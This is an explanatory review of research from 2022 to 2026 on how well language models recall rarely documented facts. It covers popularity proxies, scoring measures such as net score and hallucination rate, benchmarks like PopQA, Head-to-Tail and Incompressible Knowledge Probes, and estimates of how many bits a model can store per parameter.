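# How accurately language models recall rarely documented facts, 2022 to 2026

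## Rare facts and how answers about them are scored

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Pre-training sets these numbers by having the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns most of its facts at this stage. Post-training then teaches it to respond to people by answering a question instead of continuing it, and sometimes by replying "I don't know."

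Some facts appear in a language model's training data far more often than others. A vast number of web pages mention London, and they repeat basic facts about the city in many different wordings. The date of birth of Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, may appear in the training data only a few times, or never. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) uses London and Güzel as examples of a prominent and a rarely documented entity, based on how many statements each has in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion structured database.

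A rare fact is one that few documents state. It can be simple, such as a minor painter's birthplace, and it can be about someone famous. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA test. One of its sample questions is about the exact date on which the Recording Industry Association of America certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold (October 23, 2018).

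### Why most things are rare

Lopsided counts are normal in text. Rank the words of a long text from most to least frequent, and the frequency of each comes out at roughly a constant divided by its rank:

frequency ≈ C / rank

Under Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so the second most common word should occur half as often as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. This is an example of a power law, in which a quantity falls as a fixed power of rank. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The law is only approximate, since "and" occurs well over a third as often as "the". *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of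 the law to more than 30,000 texts, and the most successful version fitted a little over 40% of them.

Nobody has settled why words follow this pattern. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, says the origins "remain elusive" after decades of theorizing and proposes an explanation based on grammar and meaning. A simpler explanation may work for cities and books. The review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* ranks a rich-get-richer process, in which a best-selling book gains new buyers in proportion to those it already has, among the two most important mechanisms. The amount written about a subject plausibly grows the same way, because people write about what they have read about.

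Popularity is at least as uneven among entities as frequency is among words. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorted film titles by their number of IMDb votes and divided them into three groups, each with a third of all the votes. The head contained 767 titles, the torso 4,113, and the tail 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles. An average head film therefore had nearly ten thousand times as many votes as an average tail film. Citations of scientific papers are also uneven, though less so. In a sample of 1.92 million papers, *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) found that 36.9% had two citations or fewer, while 178 had more than 4,096.

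The share of rare facts in a test depends heavily on how its questions are chosen. Nearly all facts drawn evenly from a database are obscure, while most questions that people type into search engines concern well-known things. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) criticizes Natural Questions, a widely used set of search queries, because popular subjects often dominate it.

### The long tail and how researchers measure it

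The long tail is the many entities and facts that each appear in few documents. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) say in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the term has no single agreed definition. Their survey covers languages with little text online, cultures that get little coverage on the English-language web, specialist fields, and events too recent or too old to have much written about them.

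Tests define "tail" facts differently. Sun and colleagues set the cutoff at the last third of total popularity. Draetta and colleagues set a cutoff for each category at the number of Wikidata statements that separates the top 20% of entities from the rest, and also required a tail entity to have a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, call the original questions predominantly "tail" knowledge, but they infer this from how the questions were made hard, not from a count of documents. "Tail" scores from different tests may therefore cover facts of quite different obscurity, so it is safer to compare scores on the same test over time.

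Most of these lines rely on a popularity proxy, a countable stand-in for how often a fact occurs in the training text. The most direct proxy is the number of matching documents. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They processed 2.1 terabytes of text with software that links names to database entries, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. Then they read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained the answer, and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting mentions of just one of the two names is easier, but for rare facts, those whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, that count no longer tracked whether models answered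 correctly.

Counting matching documents requires the training text, which the companies behind the leading models keep private. Kandpal and colleagues found that trivia questions ranked in much the same order by number of matching documents across five public collections of text (rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97), which suggests that a public collection can substitute for a private one. Most of those questions, though, concerned things with between a hundred and a hundred thousand matching documents, so the agreement is weaker evidence about the rarest facts.

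Page views are an easier way to estimate how rare a fact is. PopQA, the 14,000-question test in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, rates the popularity of each question by the monthly Wikipedia views of its subject, which anyone can look up even if the model's training data isn't public. But views measure how often people look up a subject, not how often it appears in the text a model learns from. They are also counted per subject rather than per fact, so the date of Underwood's Gold record would get the same popularity score as any other fact about Underwood.

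A third proxy is the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a subject. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) treats an entry with no counterpart in any other language as local knowledge, and an entry with many counterparts as global. *ECLeKTic* (2025), which tests whether models carry knowledge from one language to another, states the assumption behind this proxy, which is that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a topic, its speakers have probably written little about it elsewhere. The proxy works well for judging whether a fact is rare in a particular language, such as Hindi, but less well as a general measure, because a topic covered in only one edition may still have plenty of text in that language.

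For scientific papers, the natural measure of rarity is the citation count. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) uses it as a proxy for how often a paper's details repeat in training data. Zhong and colleagues tested this proxy against Google results and two open training collections, and found that papers with more citations had more hits in both on average. The check was messy, however. One uncited paper with the short title "Is this tragic or comic" returned 49.3 million Google results, nearly all of them presumably about something else. In the open collections, papers with four citations or fewer had average counts near zero, which fits the overall trend but means that citation counts cannot separate rare from very rare papers with much confidence.

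The proxies are only moderately correlated. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared them over 35,868 entities and found a correlation of 0.335 between page views and frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text (both on logarithmic scales), so either one accounts for about a ninth of the variation in the other. Some of the gap is probably due to counting errors, since the sports broadcaster ESPN was counted only once in the sample of roughly 100 million tokens (words and pieces of words), which is hard to believe. Even so, the low correlation is a good reason not to treat "few page views" and "few documents" as the same thing.

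### Recall and search

Parametric recall means answering from the weights alone, without search or supplied documents. A model with a search tool can instead find a page about Güzel and read the answer there, so what its weights hold matters much less. If a score mixes the two, a higher score could mean that models have learned more rare facts or only that they have gained access to search. Haas and colleagues therefore designed their test to run without tools.

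*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) also defines factual knowledge as answering short questions without outside help. It distinguishes between facts the model never stored and facts it stored but cannot recall, though an ordinary test scores both failures the same way.

### Scoring an answer

Most tests of short factual answers grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is not attempted, also called an abstention, when the model declines to answer or says it does not know. The counts of the three grades are *c*, *i* and *n*, respectively. In an invented example, two models get the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right, gets 50 wrong and declines 10. Model B gets 35 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 55.

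| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + i + n) | 40% | 35% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c / (c + i) | 44.4% | 77.8% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + n) | 42.1% | 48.3% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + n) | 83.3% | 15.4% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + n) | −10 | +25 |

A has the higher accuracy, but B scores better on every other measure, including the hallucination rate, where lower is better. A gave five more correct answers than B but also forty more wrong ones, and accuracy is the only measure here that does not penalize those wrong answers.

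Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite weakness, since a model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with plain accuracy in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is an average that stays low if either part is low. They point out that a model can still gain by guessing, and always does when its chance of being right is better than even. The formula gives an even lower threshold, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds roughly half the model's current F-score, which for A is about 21%.

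They suggest penalizing errors directly, with one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus *p* for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *p* / (1 + *p*). Net score sets *p* = 1, so the threshold is 50%; at *p* = 9 it would be 90%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) made net score the main measure of its test, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs on each new model. The firm's October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps net score as the main measure. The test adds a fourth grade for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. These answers count in every denominator, including that of the hallucination rate, but never as right or wrong.

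A model that declines every question gets a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original paper. How often a model declines depends partly on its instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, and the same model may well guess more often without that instruction.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of these numbers to misread because its denominator leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the correct one, not the chance that a user meets a false statement. A's rate is 83%, but it gave false answers to 50 questions in 100. A third model that got 90 right, got 9 wrong and declined one would have a hallucination rate of 90%, worse than A's, but would have given false answers to only 9 questions in 100. Multiplying the hallucination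 rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions that received false answers. GPT-5, with 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate when AA-Omniscience launched, gave false answers to about half the questions, which were chosen to be hard.

Other researchers define "hallucination rate" differently. Sun and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions, which would give A 50% and B 10%. Zhong and colleagues ask models to list a paper's authors. They add the number of invented names to the number of missing ones and divide by the number of distinct names across the model's list and the real one, so leaving out an author also raises the rate.

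A higher headline score is, by itself, weak evidence about rare facts. The model may have stored more of them, become better at retrieving those it had already stored, guessed more often, or used search. The two remaining questions are whether models have become more accurate on rare facts since 2022 when they answer from their own weights and, if so, whether that accuracy is improving more slowly than the headline scores.

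## How accuracy fell with rarity in the tests of 2022 and 2023

Three research groups measured how rarity affected accuracy in 2022 and 2023, each using a different proxy for popularity. All three found that models did much worse on rare facts, but they disagreed about how much increasing model size would help. Their results are the natural baseline for later models.

### Accuracy and document counts

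Kandpal and colleagues tested how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of relevant documents in its training data. They took questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's, as in the Dante example. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared with the answer in the most documents. They discarded questions with no relevant documents because they assumed the name-linking software had made a mistake, but this may also have removed some of the rarest facts.

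Their main tests used GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM models, with 560 million to 176 billion. Both families have open weights and public training text. Each prompt contained four solved examples and then the question, with no supporting text. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training text contained about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about ten thousand. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

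Questions about rare things were, if anything, easier when the answer was there to read. To check whether these questions were simply harder, the researchers used Natural Questions items that five people had answered with the source text in front of them, and scored one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo showed the same pattern when the prompt included the right paragraph from Wikipedia.

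The researchers also ran an experiment to test whether relevant documents cause recall. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web text. Then they picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every relevant document for those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had started with many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had started with few, because the first model had mostly failed them already. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents cause recall of common facts, but much weaker evidence about rare ones.

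### The estimate of one quintillion parameters

How large would a model have to be to answer rare questions well? Kandpal and colleagues took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. The points lay very close to a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit):

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

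On such a line, every tenfold increase in size adds the same *b* points, so each further point takes more parameters than the last. Extending the line suggests that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match people or a strong specialized question-answering system, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The paper's introduction instead gives the example of one quadrillion (10¹⁵), a thousand times fewer, but that was also far out of reach.

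The estimate is less reliable than the close fit suggests. The BLOOM models span about two and a half powers of ten in size, and the line extends almost seven powers of ten beyond the largest. The target was also strange for parametric recall, since the people had the source text in front of them and the specialized system retrieved documents. The line applies only to larger versions of BLOOM, and later models also changed in their training text and methods, so it is hard to say how accurate the forecast was.

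Kandpal and colleagues did not expect more data to help much either, even five times as much text, for example. Nor did they expect more varied sources to do much better, because different web collections cover much the same facts. They found retrieval more promising. When they used BM25, a standard search method that matches words, to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to each prompt, GPT-Neo became more accurate at every level of rarity. It gained most on questions about the rarest facts, although BM25 found the answer a little less often for rare facts.

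### PopQA

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reached a more pessimistic conclusion about model size. Its question set, PopQA, is built from Wikidata statements that link a subject to an answer, such as a film to its director. The questions cover 16 kinds of relationship, each with its own template, such as "Who is the author of [subject]?" PopQA oversamples popular subjects by design, so a model's overall score depends on that mix, and the scores by popularity are more informative.

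They tested ten models. The strongest, the davinci-003 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 35% of all questions correctly, compared with 25% for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. On the 4,000 least popular questions, davinci-003 got 19%, the 20-billion GPT-Neo 16% and its 6-billion version 15%. Accuracy clearly rose with model size for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views, but stayed fairly flat for less popular ones. The researchers concluded that larger models can reliably recall somewhat less popular facts, but that no practical size would let them do the same for much rarer facts.

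Some of those correct tail answers were probably guesses. A place's name often suggests its country, and "red" is a reasonable guess for any question about color. Accuracy on the country questions was high at every level of popularity, which is hard to explain by recall. Correct guesses would keep the tail scores above zero even if the models recalled nothing. If guesses made up most of the 15%, a rise to 19% could mean a large proportional gain in facts recalled.

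Kandpal and colleagues, writing at the same time, described larger models as "highly beneficial" for rare facts. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because both found that larger models did better, but that the gains were far too slow to solve the problem. They also used different proxies for popularity. Kandpal and colleagues have cleaner evidence on the effect of size, because the BLOOM models were all trained on the same text. The 15%, 16% and 19% come from two model families, and the prompts included 15 solved examples for GPT-Neo but none for GPT-3.

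Retrieval changed the PopQA results much more than model size did. The researchers used Contriever, a search system that matches texts by meaning, to add one Wikipedia paragraph to each prompt. With this help, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the unaided davinci-003 on the 4,000 least popular questions. Davinci-003 gained about 7 points over the whole test, because the paragraph turned 17% of all answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and 14% of those where it hurt. Without retrieval, davinci-003 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black*, but when given a paragraph about another director, Noel Black, it answered "Noel Black."

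Retrieval hurt accuracy mostly on popular subjects, where the model could already answer correctly without it. The researchers therefore tried retrieving only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold, set separately for each kind of relationship. In their best version, the model wrote its own background passage before answering questions about subjects above the threshold. This version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method applied to every question.

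### Head-to-Tail

Sun and colleagues asked 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects, with equal numbers from the head, torso and tail. They told the models to answer briefly and to say "unsure" if they did not know. ChatGPT graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgment on 98% of a sample of 840. The table gives results for 7 of the 16 models, as percentages of all questions in each group.

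| Model | Correct, head | Correct, torso | Correct, tail | Wrong, tail | Declined, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 |
| ChatGPT | 29.4 | 21.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 80.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 25.9 | 18.7 | 8.7 | 90.9 | 0.4 |
| LLaMA 33B | 26.0 | 19.8 | 8.8 | 88.6 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.0 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 91.9 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 19.0 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 84.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.4 |

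Every model in the table did worse at each step from head to tail, but the size of the drop varied widely by subject. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% to 11% on films but only from 23% to 17% on books. Even on the head academic questions, its accuracy was only 16%, presumably because a famous scholar gets far less coverage than a famous film. The rarity of the relationship mattered much less than the rarity of the entity, and some models did slightly better on the rarer relationships.

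Sun and colleagues concluded that a larger model does not automatically know more. Their main example was Meta's LLaMA family, in which the 65-billion-parameter model did no better than the 33-billion one although both had the same training data. They suggested that once a model is large enough, the amount of training text matters more. That may be right, but one pair of models is weak evidence, and accuracy did rise with size among the smaller LLaMA models. From 7 to 33 billion parameters, head accuracy rose by 7 points and tail accuracy by 3.4. Rare facts therefore fell further behind in points, although their accuracy rose more in proportion, by 63% against 37%.

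The change from ChatGPT to GPT-4 is even stronger evidence against a stagnant tail. Accuracy on tail questions doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, and the gain in percentage points was nearly as large as the gain on head questions. Some of this may be because GPT-4 answered more often, since the share of tail questions it declined was 15 points lower and the share it got wrong was 5 points higher. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the comparison is little help in judging the effect of parameter count. But it shows that accuracy on rare facts could still rise quickly from one release to the next.

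Differences in how often models declined to answer make other comparisons harder to interpret too. Llama 2 70B scored lower than the older LLaMA 65B on every group, but it declined more than half of the tail questions, while LLaMA 65B declined almost none. GPT-4 was more cautious on obscure subjects than on famous ones. Its hallucination rate, in the AA-Omniscience sense, works out at about 39% on the head and 20% on the tail, whereas Llama 2's rose from 36% to 41%.

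A small change to the prompt could also change these scores. The standard prompt included one answerable example, about the capital of China. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with an example of the same kind as the question, ChatGPT's tail accuracy rose from 9.5% to 15.4% and its wrong answers from 10.5% to 20.2%. A model's accuracy could therefore differ by about six points between tests because of the prompt alone.

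### Countries and languages

Rarity also has a geography. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions, in about 200 countries. They scored each number by its relative error:

error = |answer − true value| / (the larger of the two)

An exact answer scores 0, and a very wrong one scores close to 1. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. The error also rose steadily from richer to poorer countries, from 0.346 in the high-income group to 0.480 in the low-income group. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions.

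Some of the gap between rich and poor countries may reflect the statistics themselves. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, for example, so 100% is a safe guess there but a bad one for Chad. But Moayeri and colleagues also tested a Cohere model with and without web search. Search cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap in error between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. The figures for poor countries were evidently available online, but the model could not recall them without search.

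The newest comparable measurement is from November 2026. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages of Nigeria, which lets them separate a missing fact from trouble with the language. The averages for English and Yoruba, the language with the lowest scores, were:

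| Question about | Asked in English | Asked in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% |

The country a question was about affected accuracy more than the language it was asked in. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, the strongest models in the test, scored 66% to 79% on the American and British questions in English, but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. Language mostly affected the other models. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 kept nearly all of their accuracy on American and British facts when asked in the Nigerian languages, while Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3 kept about a third. Letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference, which rules out difficulty writing the answer as the cause of the lower scores. The models may still have had difficulty understanding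 the question or recalling the fact from it.

The 30-point gap between countries probably overstates the general one. A single survey report from 2024 supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so a model that had not learned from that report would fail most of the test. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the report's recency does not explain the low scores, because models did just as badly on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census, but there were only three such questions. When they gave Claude Opus 5 a broader English test on all 54 African countries, it scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on official statistics. They attribute the low statistics score to the figures being in tables inside PDF files, while training text is mostly prose. The best models are therefore now much weaker on obscure numbers about Africa than on well-known facts about it.

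*WorldBench* and *NaijaFacts* show that the gap still exists, but not whether it has narrowed since 2023, because *WorldBench* measured the size of errors and *NaijaFacts* counts right answers. *ListQA* (2026), which has models list facts drawn from Wikipedia, also found the worst results on Africa and Asia, for every model family and size it tested. These results have little effect on its overall score, because 78% of the test is about North America.

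### The view at the end of 2023 and the missing reruns

By the end of 2023, the usual view among these researchers was that recall depends on how often a fact appears in training text, that recall of rare facts improves too slowly with model size for larger models to solve the problem, and that models should look such facts up. Kandpal and colleagues thought that scaling up models and data alone would probably not be enough. Sun and colleagues proposed keeping less popular facts in databases like Wikidata, which models could query when needed. This was a sensible reading of the evidence, but most of the evidence came from models with little or no post-training, and GPT-4's doubled score on rare facts already fitted the view poorly.

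The most obvious way to check this view would be to rerun PopQA and Head-to-Tail on today's leading models. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Head-to-Tail. Researchers still use PopQA, but there seem to be no scores by popularity for leading models of 2025 or 2026 that are comparable to those from 2022.

Recent uses of PopQA mostly involve small models or parts of the test. *KARLA* (2026), a paper on connecting models to a database of facts, uses only 1,399 entities with fewer than 100 weekly page views, and turns the questions into sentences for the model to complete. *LMEnt* (2025) breaks down PopQA accuracy by popularity, but only for models with one to two billion parameters. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) ran the full test on six open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to measure the benefit of a new training method, which added 7.0 points on the least popular quarter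 of the questions and 12.3 on the most popular. This resembles the old pattern, in which popular facts gained more, but the result is for one training method and does not measure the progress of models since 2022.

Newer tests of rare facts also leave it unclear how much models have improved. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by their number of Wikidata statements and found that GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the expected facts about the least popular group and 47% about the most popular. This drop is smaller than GPT-4's on Head-to-Tail, but the tasks and groups differ. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered 75% of a set of "long-tailed" questions correctly, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.74%, which would be 35 out of 39. Either models had improved greatly since GPT-3 scored 19% on the PopQA tail, or these facts were much less rare. Determining which would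 require an older model's score on the same questions.

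## How model size limits the facts a model can store

A model's weights can store only a finite amount of information, so its size must limit how many facts it can hold. That limit explains poor recall of rare facts only if today's models come close to it. It also matters whether newer models fit more facts into the same space than older ones did.

### Why a founding year takes up space

A language model can multiply 17 by 23 without having seen that problem before, because a few rules cover every multiplication. But it can't derive the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810) from any rule or from the town's name or location, so it has to guess unless the year is stored in its weights.

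Information theory measures the size of such a fact in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Picking one answer out of *n* equally likely ones takes log₂ *n* bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) assumes about 500 plausible founding years for an institution, which works out to about 9 bits. A model that has learned that the towns of a region mostly date from the same two centuries needs fewer than 8 bits for the year, but still more than zero. Li argues that this separates facts from skills. Better training can teach a small model to reason as well as an older, larger one, but no training method lets a model deduce the year 1810 from the name "Eliot."

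### Two bits per parameter, or 3.6

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store per parameter. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not Bojie Li, who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.) They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people and drew nearly every detail at random, so they could calculate how many bits the collection contained. They trained models from scratch on only these biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. With enough training, the models reached about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width.

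The cost of one person is easy to calculate:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

Each person's biography contains about 48 bits of information beyond the name, which takes about 24 parameters to store. The biographies also state the city where each person works, but the employer determines the city, so storing it takes almost no extra capacity. At the same rate of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than that.

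Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated model capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and used random data to measure capacity. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorize it. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount each model memorized rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as its capacity. A 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 25 billion bits by this measure. The 2-bit figure is closer to what a factual test measures, because random sequences contain no facts to ask about.

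Other experiments give different estimates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorized random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found about 2 bits per parameter in one test of a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights that developers add to a finished model, and treats this figure as a lower bound. The number of bits a model can store per parameter is therefore uncertain by a factor of four or more. The studies of whole models agree more closely that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

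Although 7 billion parameters should be enough to hold all of Wikipedia, models a hundred times larger fail on facts that Wikipedia states, partly because models store 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appears 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of biography, models stored 20 times less about people who appeared 100 times in training, but only 1.3 times less about people who appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker in front of the biographies reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, apparently because the models learned which text was worth storing.

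A fact that appears in five web pages is much rarer than anything in these experiments, and the number of exposures probably limits recall of such facts well before the weights are full. Lu and colleagues (2024), whom Li cites, estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Larger models may also need fewer exposures. Li cites Chang and colleagues (2024), who found that models with 7 billion parameters picked up facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. A larger model that recalls more rare facts may have more room to store them or may learn more from each document, and the estimates of bits per parameter cannot separate these two effects.

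### A test built in seven tiers

A newer test, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (IKP), has the reruns that PopQA and Head-to-Tail lack. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, gave the same 1,400 questions to 201 models from 27 companies, including GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. IKP grew out of his habit, over three years, of asking each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o identified the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

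The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. The hard ones come from Wikidata and from databases of computer scientists, since a model cannot write questions about facts it cannot recall. Each question's tier depends on which of six reference models, ordered from weakest to strongest, answered it correctly. For example, a question belongs to tier 4 if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six models failed. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker model answered them correctly and a stronger one did not.

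Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. The score is plain accuracy, so declining to answer scores no higher than a wrong answer. When a question is about a computer scientist, the tested model has to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author to get full credit, and it gets half a point for the field alone. The overall score is the average of the scores on the seven tiers.

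Li plotted the scores of 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of their size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.91):

accuracy ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points, and each doubling adds 4.8. The slopes of the separate tiers differ widely:

| Tier | Reference model | Sample question | Points per tenfold increase | Points per doubling |
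|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 | 8.9 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 | 6.7 |
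| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The last two rows are weak evidence that size barely helps with the rarest facts. The slope is calculated only from open-weight models, which were bound to do badly on tier 6 because it consists of questions that Kimi K2.5, one of the largest of them, got wrong. Within a tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while models are too small, climbs steeply, and then flattens near 100%. Most of these models are at the top of the curve for tier 1 and at the bottom for tiers 6 and 7. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same kind of curve in models' recall of scholarly references. The S shape is a reason to doubt the estimate of a quintillion parameters that Kandpal and colleagues got from BLOOM, because a straight line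 fitted to the bottom of such a curve overestimates the required size.

The overall slope also depends heavily on the design. The smallest reference model should, by design, answer about one tier in seven, and the fifth, which is some 2,000 times larger, about five in seven. That alone implies a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 16 that Li found. However, nearly 90 other models from many companies also fall near the same line, which the design does not guarantee, and this is evidence that size matters. The R² of 0.91 overstates the fit, since Li had left out some open-weight models that declined to answer unusually often or that post-training seemed to have damaged. On a set of 100 open-weight models with known release dates, the R² was 0.81.

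*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which did not use such tiers, also suggests that larger models recall more. It asked 1,094 questions about long-tail facts and recorded whether a model gave all, some or none of the verified answers. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions for which the model gave no verified answer fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion, or about 9.5 percentage points per doubling. The share answered completely rose from under 2% to 32%.

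### Tier 7 and lucky guesses

The best models answer 20% to 28% of tier 7 correctly, but this probably doesn't show the beginning of progress on extremely rare facts. SmolLM2-360M, which has only 362 million parameters, scores 18% on this tier, slightly more than GPT-5 and well above Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 10%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same family scores 3%. A model as small as SmolLM2-360M cannot store more facts about obscure hills and rivers than Opus 4.6 does, so most of its correct answers must be guesses or grading errors.

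Some tier 7 questions are not obscure. Li found nine with success rates above 25%, including one at 64%. Others were in tier 7 because the answer key was wrong. When Li corrected the key for a handful of questions, they all moved to tier 5, because models had been giving the right answer. Tier 6 is therefore the better measure of how well models recall rare facts, though it too covers only part of the long tail. Of the 600 questions in tiers 5 to 7, 259 are about computer scientists.

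### Do newer models store more in the same space?

On many tests, small models now do as well as much larger ones did two or three years ago. Xiao and colleagues named this trend the "densing law" in 2024 and estimated that capability per parameter doubles roughly every three and a half months. If that held for facts, a new model would store far more of them than an old one of the same size.

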